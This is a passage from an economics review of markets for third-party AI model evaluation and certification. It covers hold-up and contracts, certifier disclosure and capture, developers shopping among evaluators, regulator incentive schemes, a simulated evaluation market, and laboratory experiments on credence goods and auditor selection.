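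This seems to contradict Hausch and Che's finding that contracts are worthless for cooperative investment when the parties can renegotiate. The two results rest on different assumptions about what a court can verify. Hausch and Che assumed that a court can verify whether the parties traded, but nothing about quality. Stremitzer replies that their model already implies some minimum standard, because a court could hardly tell whether someone delivered a widget unless it could tell a widget from something else. For AI, the evaluator would supply the expert testimony. It would have to judge whether the agent meets the standard, and be right often enough, but would not have to put a value on the agent.

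The bank's contract has practical limits. The developer spends 40 and then has a 16% chance of failing, which would cost it another 25. A small company might not accept that gamble without extra pay, and some companies could not pay the 25 or deposit it in advance. If the developer can pay nothing back, the most the bank can pay for a pass without losing money is about 86, and *e* falls to 0.55. This is the same level as when the certificate only provided information and the developer kept the whole gain. The contract still protects the developer from hold-up and from the bank's pessimism, but it no longer corrects for the test's errors.

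Renegotiation is harmless once the test result is known, because any change in the price would make one side worse off. It can do damage after the developer has spent money on safety but before the test. A developer that dislikes risk would swap a gamble worth 80 on average for a certain 75, and the bank would gain 5 on average by agreeing. But a developer that foresees this swap has no reason to spend the money. Testing soon after the safety work is done leaves less time to renegotiate.

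Stremitzer also notes that the price may have to be extremely high if the benchmark is close to the best or worst possible quality, because extra investment then hardly changes the chance of meeting it. An AI test that almost every model passes has the same problem. In Göller and Stremitzer (2014), *Breach Remedies Inducing Hybrid Investments*, a contract that names a sufficiently high quality level gives the seller the right incentive both to cut its own costs and to improve the product. The seller then owes damages for any shortfall, so a court has to put a figure on the buyer's loss, which would be hard if the product were an AI agent with poor judgement.

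### How much an evaluator chooses to reveal

Even an honest evaluator may prefer to disclose very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a monopoly certifier that decides what to disclose about sellers who know their own quality. In a range of settings, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

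Suppose that models come in every quality from 0 to 100 in equal numbers, and that buyers assume the worst of a model without a certificate. If the certifier reveals exact quality for a flat fee, only developers whose models are worth more than the fee will pay. The most profitable fee is 50, which half the developers pay, so the certifier collects an average of 25 per developer. If the certifier instead gives every applicant the same certificate, buyers value a certified model at the average, 50, and the certifier can charge just under that. Even the best developers pay, because buyers would otherwise value their models at nothing. The certifier then earns almost twice as much as it would by revealing quality, though its certificate gives buyers no information about which models are better.

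This result depends on flat fees. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that a certifier whose fee rises with the grade can reveal everything and earn the same profit. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, reformers wanted credit rating agencies to charge flat fees in advance, so that agencies would not profit from giving better ratings. Pollrich and Strausz find that restricting an honest certifier to flat fees makes the market less transparent, though it does not harm trade in their model.

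In Lizzeri's model, a certificate that everyone gets does no harm because quality is fixed. If developers choose their quality, such a certificate has a false-pass rate of 1, and nobody invests. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) makes this point about Lizzeri's result, arguing that a certifier must reveal information to create an incentive when producers' effort affects quality.

*Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Lizzeri, even for fixed quality. In its model, the seller doesn't know the quality at first, and buyers cannot see whether she bought a test. The paper's example is a plot of land that is stable enough to build on with probability ¾. Suppose it is worth $160,000 if stable and nothing if not, so that it sells for $120,000 without a report. An engineer could charge $120,000 for a report if buyers treated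 land without one as worthless. But if buyers don't expect a report, the owner gains only $30,000 on average by getting one, so the engineer can count on no more than that.

The engineer can earn more by selling two reports, one on sinkholes and one on how compact the soil is. Each is favorable half the time, and the land is stable if either one is. If each costs just under $20,000, the owner buys both no matter what buyers expect, and the engineer earns almost $40,000. Haghpanah and colleagues prove that as the number of pieces grows, the tests that guarantee the engineer the most money come to reveal the asset's full value. An evaluator that sold separate tests for data leaks, fraud and bad advice might therefore disclose more, out of self-interest, than one selling a single seal. But the model treats the land's quality as fixed, so it does not show how selling separate tests would affect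 investment.

There are also good reasons to issue coarse certificates. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) finds that when certification is voluntary, coarse grades can inform the public better than exact ones, because they attract middling firms that would rather have no grade than a mediocre one. The paper notes that Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies products for safety, typically keeps exact test results confidential. An evaluator that reports only whether an AI model passed is therefore not necessarily exploiting its position.

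### An evaluator with market power

*Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models how a profit-seeking certifier affects the quality a seller chooses. Quality rises because buyers have some information, but it stays below the level the seller would choose if buyers had full information for free. McClure (2015), in seminar slides on the paper that share its title, attributes the shortfall to the certifier's fee, which takes part of the extra revenue from better quality.

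Something similar can happen to the bank's developer. Suppose that half of all developers have the usual cost of 62.5*e*² and the other half have twice that cost, 125*e*². With a perfect test and no fee, low-cost developers would choose an *e* of 0.8 and high-cost developers 0.4. An evaluator that cannot tell them apart could charge everyone a flat 20, the most that high-cost developers could pay, without changing either group's investment. But it earns more by offering two plans, one that costs 35 in advance and one that costs 5 in advance plus 50 if the model passes. Low-cost developers take the first plan and still choose 0.8. High-cost developers take the second, keep only half the value of a pass, and choose 0.2 instead of 0.4. The evaluator's average income rises from 20 to 25.

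The second plan does to the high-cost developer what the bank did under hold-up. The two cases are alike because, as Albano and Lizzeri found in an earlier version, *A monopolistic market for certification* (1997), quality ends up at the level a single powerful buyer would have set. Banning fees that depend on the result might not help, because the certifier in their model can reach the same outcome with a flat fee and a noisier report.

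Lizzeri finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In AI, competition also lets a developer look for the evaluator most likely to pass it, so competition may not help much when the evaluator's honesty is in doubt. A nonprofit that charges no fee, like METR, has no financial reason to be vague about its findings.

### Pass marks

An evaluator that reviews a company's practices may be able to judge the safety effort as well as the resulting model. Suppose it can observe *e* exactly and certifies any developer that reaches 0.7. The certificate is the same at 0.7 and at 0.9, so the developer gets no reward for exceeding the pass mark and stops at 0.7.

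Below the mark, however, the incentive is very strong, because a developer that falls short loses the whole price. Even if the bank takes half the gain, a developer that reaches 0.7 earns 35 and spends about 31, which is better than selling nothing. It would meet a mark as high as 0.8, where its profit falls to zero. A well-placed pass mark can thus overcome hold-up, which a test that only reported the finished model's quality could not do, but somebody has to know where to put the mark.

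Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model AI agents using such a pass mark. A person wants an AI agent to shop or send messages through her account on an online platform. The agent's developer must first adapt it to the platform, and the platform can then demand a share of the gain by threatening to block the agent. Giving users an unconditional right to employ agents would reduce this hold-up, but agents might leak other people's data or overload the platform. Zhang and Xu propose that the platform lose its right to refuse an agent once the agent meets a verified risk standard. A developer whose agent passes therefore gains a right of access instead of a higher price.

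In the paper's formula, the expected cost of risk is 0.15 / (1 + 2*i*), where *i* is the agent company's investment. To meet a standard of 0.0305, the company must invest at least 1.96. If it would have invested less on its own, and passing is worth the cost, it invests exactly 1.96.

| Who controls access | Agent company's investment | Welfare lost, compared with the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
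| The platform | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| The user | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| The user, if the agent meets the standard | 1.96 | 9.5% |

Zhang and Xu chose the values behind these figures for illustration and did not estimate them from any market. In all 14 variants of the model they tried, the company invested less under platform control than under user control. The best certification standard beat both alternatives in 13 variants. The other two predictions, that some conditions favour user control and others platform control, and that higher baseline risk calls for a stricter standard, held in 11 variants each. These counts are provisional because the draft includes a note that its list of variants should be checked against the simulation code before submission.

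Two details weaken the case for certification more than the counts do. First, the best standard is stricter than the company would choose to meet just to gain access, so the 9.5% figure assumes a further incentive, such as a subsidy or reduced liability. Second, *i* combines safety work with work that makes the agent more useful. In a version of the model loosely based on online shopping, the gain from greater productivity is worth $3.73 billion a year, while the direct gain from lower risk is worth $0.05 billion. Certification does well in this model mostly because it gets better agents onto the platform.

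Zhang and Xu show that when an evaluator has noisy measurements and demands high confidence before certifying, the standard becomes stricter in effect. A developer has to aim above the pass mark to be reasonably sure of passing, so some noise can lead it to invest more in safety than the official standard requires.

### Work that the test misses

In all these examples, safety is a single quantity, but a real agent can be good at keeping account details private and bad at noticing that a customer is confused. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, and the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. The employer may do better with a weaker reward, or none.

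Suppose the developer has ten safety engineers, each working on either leaks or judgement. The value to the bank of each kind of work is 10 times the square root of the number of engineers assigned to it. With five engineers on each, the total value is about 45. If a certificate that covers only leaks leads the developer to move four engineers from judgement to leaks, the total falls to 40, although the test scores improve. If the premium also pays for seven more engineers, all working on leaks, the total rises to 50. The certificate can therefore make the bank better or worse off, depending on whether it mainly enlarges the safety budget or mainly redirects it.

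The danger is greater when the certificate is a contract term. A price gap of 125 is the right size if the test covers everything that matters to the bank, but it gives the developer a strong reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out. Stremitzer concedes that the underinvestment Hausch and Che found is likely to return if quality has several dimensions and the court overlooks some of them. If the test is narrow, a smaller gap may be better, even though it leaves the tested kind of safety below its best level.

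### Harm to outsiders

Suppose the developer releases its model to the public whether or not the bank buys it, and an unsafe model costs outsiders 25. Making the model safe is now worth 125 in total, and the best *e* is 1. Even with a perfect certificate, the developer still chooses an *e* of 0.8, because the bank pays nothing to prevent harm to other people. After subtracting the outsiders' losses, the total gain is 35 at an *e* of 0.8, compared with 37.5 at an *e* of 1.

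Zhang and Xu's model has a similar gap. When users control access, the agent company receives only a third of the benefit from reducing risk, so it does too little to reduce it, even though the hold-up problem is smaller.

Making the developer pay the 25 whenever its model turns out to be unsafe would raise its reward to 125 and *e* to 1. A ban on releasing models that fail a perfect test would instead keep every unsafe model from the public, so outsiders would lose nothing. The best *e* would again be 0.8, and the total gain would be 40. The ban does better than the extra safety spending because, in this example, stopping an unsafe model costs less than making sure that no model is unsafe. That advantage depends on the test's accuracy, since with a false-pass rate of 0.2 a fifth of the unsafe models would still be released.

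## When the developer pays or chooses the evaluator: the models

With an honest evaluator and a false-pass rate of 0.2, the bank pays 86 for a model that passes and nothing for one that fails. A developer whose model turns out unsafe would therefore pay up to 86 for a false certificate.

A developer can try to get a favourable result in four ways. It can pay the evaluator for one, threaten to take its future business elsewhere, try several evaluators and show the buyer only the passing result (known as shopping), or keep failures secret. Bribes and threats change what an evaluator reports, but shopping and secrecy can mislead the buyer even if every evaluator reports exactly what it found.

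A fee doesn't have to cause any of these problems. Suppose the evaluator charges a flat fee of 5, paid before the test and non-refundable. It then gains nothing by passing an unsafe model. The developer's profit falls from 36 to 31, but it still chooses an *e* of 0.55. The evaluator does have a reason to pass an unsafe model if part of the fee is due only after a pass, or if it hopes to test the developer's next model. Pollrich and Strausz's argument for fees that rise with the grade assumed an honest certifier, so it doesn't apply here.

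### When an evaluator will refuse a bribe

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asks when a certifier's reputation is valuable enough to keep it honest. In his model, a long series of producers each sell one product and leave. Suppose quality is evenly distributed between 0 and 100 and only the producer knows it. An honest certifier would measure it exactly and announce it. Buyers learn the true quality after using the product, and if the certifier's report was false, they never trust that certifier again.

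If the certifier charges a fee of 25 and inspection costs it nothing, producers with quality above 50 buy a certificate. The others sell without one for 25, their average quality. Any of them could sell for 100 with a false top certificate, so each would pay a bribe of up to 75. An honest certifier earns 25 from half the producers, or 12.5 per producer on average. It will refuse the bribe if its future business is worth at least 75 today, which equals its average earnings from six producers.

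In Strausz's notation, quality runs from 0 to 1, the fee is *p* and an inspection costs *c*. His condition for honesty can be written as

*δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) ≥ *λ*(1 − *p*)

The left side is the value today of all future honest profit. A share 1 − 2*p* of producers buy certificates, and each certificate brings a profit of *p* − *c*. The factor *δ* is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. On the right, 1 − *p* is the largest bribe that a producer without a certificate would pay, and *λ* is the fraction of the bribe's value that reaches the certifier.

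That fraction is 1 for cash but lower for indirect rewards. Strausz gives the example of the accounting firm Andersen, which certified Enron's false accounts and allegedly received lucrative contracts for other work in return. A reward can also be a job. In De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, a firm may prefer to promise regulators good jobs later rather than bribe them in secret, because hiring former regulators shows publicly that it rewards leniency.

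The table applies Strausz's condition to different fees, with free inspections and cash bribes.

| Fee | Honest income per producer | Largest bribe | Average producers whose fees would match the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 90 | 11.3 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 75 | 6.0 |
| 29 | 12.2 | 71 | 5.8 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 60 | 7.5 |

At a fee of 10, the certifier has little honest income to lose, and producers offer larger bribes because products without a certificate sell for less. Strausz emphasises that honesty may require a fee above the one that maximises honest profit (25 here). The difference between those two fees is tiny in this example, and the danger of a very low fee seems more important.

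Certifiers are also easier to keep honest when there are fewer of them. If two certifiers split the market equally at a fee of 25, each earns half as much per producer, so it needs its share of the fees from 12 producers to match a bribe of 75. Price competition in the model therefore leaves one certifier serving the whole market at the lowest fee buyers still find credible.

The same reasoning explains why producers might need a certifier instead of building their own reputations. A certifier that takes a bribe risks losing the future fees of many producers, but it can collect only one producer's bribe at a time. If inspections are free and bribes are paid in cash, Strausz's formulas imply that a certifier serving just three producers in turn can be credible in some cases where none of them could credibly vouch for its own product.

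This reasoning depends on buyers discovering false certificates. If they discovered only one in five, the certifier's future income would have to be five times as large to keep it honest, equivalent to 30 average producers instead of six. Reputation should therefore do less to keep an evaluator honest about leaks, which are hard to trace, than about failures that the bank's staff will notice within a few months.

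### Clients who might not come back

Strausz's producers leave after one sale, so they can't punish a certifier for failing them. A developer that keeps releasing new models can.

Suppose an evaluator has ten clients, each bringing in a profit of 5 a year. A client leaves if the evaluator fails its model, and all ten leave if anyone discovers a false pass. Failing a model loses the evaluator 5 a year, while a false pass puts all 50 at risk, so the evaluator does better by being honest if the chance of discovery is above 10%. With two equal clients, the chance would have to be above 50%. The threshold in this example is the client's share of the evaluator's profit. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so an evaluator that specialises in them will find it hard to keep every client's share small.

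*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) finds a similar effect in a model of credit rating agencies. These agencies judge how likely a bond or other investment is to default, and the issuer usually pays their fees. In the model, an agency is more inclined to inflate ratings for issuers that come back often or have more to sell.

Reputation may fail to discipline a rating agency even without a dominant client. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) finds that reputation works only if a large enough fraction of the agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings. An agency can therefore build trust with accurate ratings and later exploit it, so a good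 record alone does not guarantee that future ratings will be accurate. The paper cites the rising share of subprime mortgage securities with top ratings as some support, and it advocates a different business model called "platform-pays".

An AI evaluator that also earned steady money from simpler work, such as testing hospital software, would presumably have more to lose from a scandal. But it matters who buys the other work. After Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting in the United States. Strausz warned that this could make capture more likely, because it reduced what auditors could expect to earn by staying honest. The warning is reasonable if auditors would lose the consulting work only by being dishonest. If a client can also cancel it after an honest but unwelcome audit, the consulting works more like a bribe. Income from customers unrelated to the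 developer still gives an evaluator something to lose, but the developer cannot withdraw it.

### Shopping among honest evaluators

Suppose there are several honest evaluators, each with a false-pass rate of 0.2, and their errors are independent. The developer sees each result in private and shows the bank only a pass. With two evaluators, an unsafe model fails both tests with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it passes at least one with probability 0.36. With three, that probability rises to 0.488. Using these probabilities as the false-pass rate in the earlier formula gives the following results.

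| Evaluators available | Effective false-pass rate | *e* chosen | Price of a passed model | Joint gain, before the cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 86 | 36.1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 46 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three honest evaluators therefore leave the developer with no reason to invest in safety, although one would have led it to choose 0.55.

The bank in the table knows how many evaluators the developer can try, and it lowers the price it offers accordingly. A more trusting bank might keep paying 86 for a model with a pass. With three evaluators available, that price would still lead the developer to invest in safety, with an *e* of about 0.35, because a safe model is still more likely to get a pass. But only about 53% of the models with a pass would be safe, so the bank would be paying 86 for models worth 53 on average.

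In Bolton and colleagues' model, some investors see through inflated ratings, while others take them at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay hardly depends on the result. An agency posts a fee, forms an opinion and shows the issuer its proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. In a broad range of cases, a market with two agencies is less efficient than a market with one, because the issuer can choose which rating to buy, even though investors could in principle learn more from two ratings.

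Ratings in the model are also less accurate in booms, when more investors take ratings at face value and there is less risk that a failure will damage an agency's reputation. Better methods of assessing risk don't clearly help, because they increase both an agency's gain from inflating a rating and its chance of getting caught.

In the model, paying rating agencies a flat fee in advance, as reformers wanted after the financial crisis, would remove their incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers could still hide ratings they dislike. Bolton and colleagues therefore also recommend requiring disclosure of every rating. They add that an agency paid in advance may put less effort into its work, so someone may need to oversee its methods. Even full disclosure would not prevent what they call implicit shopping, which presumably includes guessing which agency will be generous and approaching only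 that one.

In the bank's example, a large enough advance fee would stop shopping without any disclosure rule. A developer whose model has failed once knows that it is unsafe. A second test would give the developer a 20% chance of earning 86, so the test is worth about 17. If each test cost 18 in advance, nobody would buy a second one, and *e* would stay at 0.55. A fee owed only after a pass would deter far less, because trying again would risk nothing. But the 86 is everything a certified model earns, so an evaluator would have to charge about a fifth of the revenue, which seems unrealistic for a model with thousands of customers.

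Shopping is more rewarding when products are harder to judge. Bolton and colleagues cite Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), who assume that agencies report truthfully and show that noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to shop. With the bank's numbers, if each of three evaluators has a false-pass rate of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the effective rate is about 0.14 and the developer still chooses an *e* of 0.63.

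The evaluators' errors must also differ for the developer to gain by going to a second one. If all three ran the same test with the same blind spot, they would pass the same unsafe models. Differences in AI evaluators' methods therefore make a second opinion more useful to an honest buyer, but they also help a developer find an evaluator that will pass its model.

### Control over publication

The harm in the shopping example comes from hiding failures. If two evaluators both test every model and publish every result, an unsafe model has to pass twice to look safe. The false-pass rate falls to 0.04, and the developer chooses an *e* of 0.76. With the same two tests, the developer chooses an *e* of 0.24 if it can hide a failure.

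Secrecy can do damage even when there is only one evaluator and it never makes mistakes. Suppose the evaluator has time to test only half the models and picks them at random after the developers have spent their money. If it publishes every result, a developer has a 50% chance of being tested, in which case it earns 100 for a safe model and nothing for an unsafe one. Untested models sell for their average value of 40, which no single developer can affect. A developer's expected reward for extra safety is therefore 50, and it chooses an *e* of 0.4.

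If developers can hide failures, the bank pays about 19 for any model without a report, because some of those models are untested but safe. A failure then costs the developer only 81, and *e* falls to 0.32. If the bank knew that every model had been tested, hiding a failure would achieve nothing, because a missing report could only mean the model had failed.

Secrecy can also affect which evaluator a developer approaches first. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2010), which Bolton and colleagues also discuss, find that sellers may start with the strictest certifier if buyers won't learn about a failed attempt. The bank would then see a more lenient evaluator's certificate without knowing that a stricter one had rejected the model.

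### Why the seller might be the right one to pay

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) gives a reason to prefer payment by the seller, although payment by buyers seems a natural answer to these problems. Suppose a good product is worth 100 and costs 60 to make, a poor one is worth 20 and costs nothing, and 40% of sellers can make the good one. Without certification, buyers can't tell the products apart and would pay at most the average value of 52, so a good seller can't cover its costs and stays out of the market.

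If sellers pay, a good seller buys a certificate and charges 100. A poor seller doesn't, and the buyer can infer poor quality from the missing certificate. The buyer learns the quality of both products, although the certifier inspects only the good one. Stahl and Strausz call the certificate a signal in this case.

If buyers pay, certification works as an inspection. A seller with a poor product can bluff by asking a high price and hoping that the buyer won't check. If buyers always checked, these sellers would stop bluffing and the checks would be a waste of money. But they would all bluff if buyers never checked. In equilibrium, they bluff some of the time and buyers check some of the time, so some poor products still sell at a high price. The certifier sells the most inspections when buyers are most uncertain, so it sets its fee to keep them uncertain.

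The main results still hold if a seller capable of high quality can choose to make the poor product instead. Adding that choice makes the model more like the case of a developer deciding whether to invest in safety.

These results depend on the certifier being honest. Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier can commit to reporting the truth, and they deliberately leave capture aside. They conclude that switching credit ratings from issuer-pays to investor-pays is worthwhile only if capture is significantly worse when issuers pay. They also doubt that the switch would remove the temptation to cheat. A seller with a poor product would still like to bribe the certifier, whoever ordered the test, and a buyer might pay for an unfavourable report to get a lower price.

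One of their examples is the car industry, where suppliers request about 80% of the tests on parts. Buyers can later see whether the parts work, so a dishonest tester is likely to be found out. This reasoning fits an AI agent's everyday errors fairly well, but not its rare or untraceable ones.

Their conclusion can also change if someone subsidises the tests. When buyers can order tests well below cost, they can deter poor sellers by checking only some of the time, which costs less than certifying every good product. Stahl and Strausz use this to defend consumer organisations that sell their results to readers. Germany's Stiftung Warentest used to order products for testing directly from manufacturers, but it now buys them in shops because it found that manufacturers had manipulated the samples. An AI evaluator that accepts a special test version from the developer faces the same risk, even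 if the developer pays it nothing.

### Paying evaluators to be vigilant

A government could take over the payments and make them depend on how well the evaluator does its job. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of doing this for private regulators, which test AI companies under government licence. A bounty pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant incentive" pays the regulator whether or not it catches any, but the government withdraws the money if it finds that the regulator missed a violation.

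In the main example, good testing costs a regulator 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor testing costs nothing and catches nobody. The government's payment is 1.2. Companies can see how good their regulator is before deciding how to behave, and the interesting case is when they behave safely only under a good regulator.

| Payment scheme | Profit of a good regulator | Profit of a poor regulator |
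|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Payment withdrawn after a missed violation | 0.2 | 0 |

A good regulator earns no bounty because companies behave safely when it is present, so it catches nobody. Regulators therefore stop investing in good tests, and companies become unsafe again. With the vigilant incentive, a good regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 and a poor one loses it. Since poor testing catches nobody here, any payment above 1 makes good testing worthwhile.

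Bova and colleagues then simulate companies and regulators that copy their more successful peers. The vigilant incentive leads many regulators, but not all, to test well, while the bounty has almost no effect. If companies are reckless even under a good regulator, the vigilant incentive also stops working. A good regulator then keeps its payment only 36% of the time, because it has to catch two competing companies, and it loses about 0.57 on average. Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this, because in some of these cases the benefits of faster development outweigh the risk, so strict testing would do more harm than good. They accept that larger payments are justified when much of the harm falls on outsiders.

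The scheme depends on the government discovering violations that a regulator missed, just as Strausz's depends on buyers discovering false certificates. A government that could do this reliably would already have much of the expertise it wants to buy. The model also assigns companies to regulators, so it doesn't cover companies shopping for a favourable one. Bova and colleagues expect that, if the market set regulators' fees, companies would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favourably. They leave collusion and capture to future work.

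### A simulated market for evaluation

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes both money and repeated attempts in one simulation. Six AI developers compete for customers over 40 monthly rounds, and an evaluator publishes their scores. Simple rules make the decisions in one version, while language models play the developers, the regulator and the funders in another.

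Dave and colleagues studied capture by making the evaluator a company that charges for each submission. In the language-model version, a developer could submit up to ten times a round, and the evaluator kept the best score. Developers who paid also got early information about how new tests would be scored. The set-up draws on real cases such as Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Repeated submission lets a developer shop for a high score from a single evaluator. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of ten scores for equally good models will average about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

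The two versions gave different results for how this affected competition. Market concentration rose in the rule-based version, which Dave and colleagues ran from 30 random starting points, though the rise could easily have been chance (*p* of about 0.20). Concentration fell in both runs with language models. They had only two such runs, so they treat the difference as suggestive.

The language-model runs also did not match the hypothesis that customers would move towards developers that invest in safety. One developer, Apex, gained about eight percentage points of market share while putting a slightly smaller part of its budget into safety. Dave and colleagues attribute the gain to Apex being well placed to use the extra submissions and early information. Average safety spending across developers also fell slightly.

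In both runs, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened a little, as one would expect from choosing the best score. Dave and colleagues had removed the usual delay between a test and the publication of its score, and removing it maximizes the effect of repeated submissions. They present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and two runs are too few to reliably estimate how much an evaluator's fees would distort a real market.

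## Laboratory experiments and surveys of buyers

The models of hold-up and capture mostly assume that buyers, sellers and evaluators care only about their own money and can predict what everyone else will do. Experimenters can test these assumptions by giving people the roles in such a model and paying them according to its rules. They can also change one rule at a time, such as who hires the auditor, which is hard to do in a real market. But laboratory experiments can't measure how much companies would pay for a safer AI model, so that evidence has to come from the buyers.

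### Contracts that should not work

In theory, giving the bank the right to buy a safe model at 90 does not increase the developer's incentive to invest in safety, because the bank can let the right lapse and bargain the price down to 50.

Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, tested this kind of prediction with 960 participants. The investment directly benefited the other party, as safety work does. Contrary to the theory, option contracts significantly improved the incentive to invest compared with having no contract. An earlier version of the paper, by Schmitz and Hoppe, reported the improvement with 490 participants.

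Hoppe and Schmitz tentatively suggest that a contract may serve as a reference point, an idea Hart and Moore proposed in 2008. A developer whose contract mentions 90 may feel cheated by an offer of 50 and hold out for more, or the bank may be embarrassed to offer so little. If the two settled on 70 instead, the developer would choose an *e* of 0.56 rather than 0.4, and the joint gain would rise from 30 to about 36. Fairness might matter less to a procurement department whose job is to get the price down.

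### Why liability did more than verifiability

Dulleck and colleagues created an experimental market for something like car repairs, in which only the seller knows what the customer needs. They put 936 undergraduates in groups of four sellers and four customers, who traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a customer had a 50% chance of needing an expensive repair, which cost the seller 6 points. Otherwise a cheap repair, which cost 2, was enough. A repair was worth 10 points to the customer if it worked and nothing if it didn't. Sellers posted a price for each repair, and anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points. Four points were worth a euro, and participants earned 14 euros on average for about an hour and a half.

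The experimenters varied two rules and two market conditions. Under liability, the seller had to provide a repair that worked. Under verifiability, she could provide either repair but had to charge the price of the one she provided, so the customer knew which repair he got but not whether he needed it. With reputation, customers could recognise sellers who had served them before, and with competition, they could choose among all four sellers. Each rule or condition could be present or absent, which made 16 versions of the market.

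In theory, either rule is enough. A seller who has to charge honestly can set prices of 6 and 10 and earn 4 on either repair, so she has no reason to provide the wrong one. The customer then pays 8 on average for a repair worth 10, which is better than staying away. With neither rule and no competition, sellers would always provide the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one, and customers would stop buying.

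The table gives the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

| Rule for sellers | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability worked well everywhere. Verifiability made no difference without reputation or competition, and even with both it achieved much less than liability did alone.

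Part of the reason is that sellers rarely set prices that removed the gain from cheating. Where verifiability was the only rule, only about 4% of the price pairs earned the seller the same on both repairs. The most common prices, 6 and 8, look fair because they give each side 3 points on average if the seller is honest. But they earn the seller 4 on the cheap repair and only 2 on the expensive one, so she gains by providing the cheap repair to a customer who needs the expensive one. Under this rule, customers who needed the expensive repair got the cheap one 60% of the time, compared with 53% when there was no rule.

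Better prices would not have prevented every unnecessarily expensive repair. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 on either repair, while the customer keeps 6 after a cheap repair and 2 after an expensive one. Sellers who set these prices still gave the expensive repair to 38% of the customers who needed only the cheap one. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers disliked customers ending up better off than themselves.

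Liability did more because it prevented sellers from providing repairs that didn't work. Sellers could still overcharge, and usually did, but this only moved money from the customer to the seller, and not much of it, because the two prices were usually close together.

Liability in the experiment was much stronger than courts can offer. The experimenters removed the option of an inadequate repair, so nobody had to prove anything. That rule is closer to a ban on selling models that fail a perfect test than to ordinary liability. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court often can't measure an outcome, such as whether a patient is still in pain, and that the outcome may depend on what the customer did. A bank suing over leaked account details would have to trace the leak to the agent, and the developer could blame the way the bank had set the agent up.

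Verifiability is more like a certificate that lists a developer's safety work but doesn't state whether it was enough. The comparison is loose, since the bank already knows it wants a safe agent, but the result is a reason to prefer certificates that state whether a model is good enough for a particular job.

Reputation also had limited effects. With neither rule and no competition, it raised the share of customers who bought from 45% to 63%, but sellers cheated those who needed the expensive repair about as often as before. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that customers may have become too trusting. They contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers always found out when a seller had cheated and reputation had large effects. In the repair market, a dishonest seller goes undetected whenever the customer needs only the cheap repair.

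When each customer faced a single seller, liability raised the average price paid from 7.08 to 7.77 and sellers' average profit from 2.69 to 3.44. Most of the extra profit came from selling more often. When sellers competed without reputation, liability barely changed the price, which was 5.35 without it and 5.42 with it, but cut their profit from 2.36 to 1.23, less than they could have earned by not trading. A guarantee that binds every competitor can therefore improve quality without increasing any competitor's profit. But in each market either all sellers were liable or none were, so the experiment doesn't show how much a developer could charge if it had a certificate and its rivals didn't.

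### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, ran experimental markets in which either managers or investors had the power to hire and fire the auditor. They could measure violations of independence directly, which is nearly impossible with real audits. Moving the power from managers to investors significantly reduced the proportion of violations, and further analysis suggested that fewer violations increased the total gains in the market.

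A formal transfer of power may achieve less in practice. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires a company's audit committee, not its management, to hire the auditor, but *Auditor Hiring Control* reports evidence that management is still involved.

The same party usually chooses and pays an auditor. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés separated the two roles in an experiment on social audits, which check, among other things, how a supplier treats its workers. Participants with an average age of about 20 acted as auditors, 100 in the first study and 90 in the second. Each auditor saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm was good or bad and then reported it as one or the other. The firm earned money if the auditor reported it as good, while a nonprofit gained from accurate reports and lost from inaccurate ones. The auditor received 60 tokens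 whatever she reported, but a false report carried a 5% chance of a 25-token penalty, an average loss of 1.25 tokens.

In one version, the firm paid the auditor, and one of the two firms in each group chose its auditor after seeing both auditors' past reports. The chosen auditor's costs were 50 tokens lower than the other's in the first study and 25 tokens lower in the second. An auditor who cared only about money would therefore have called every firm good in the hope of being chosen next time. In the other two versions, the experimenters matched auditors with firms at random. The firm paid the fee in one of these, and the fee came from elsewhere in the other.

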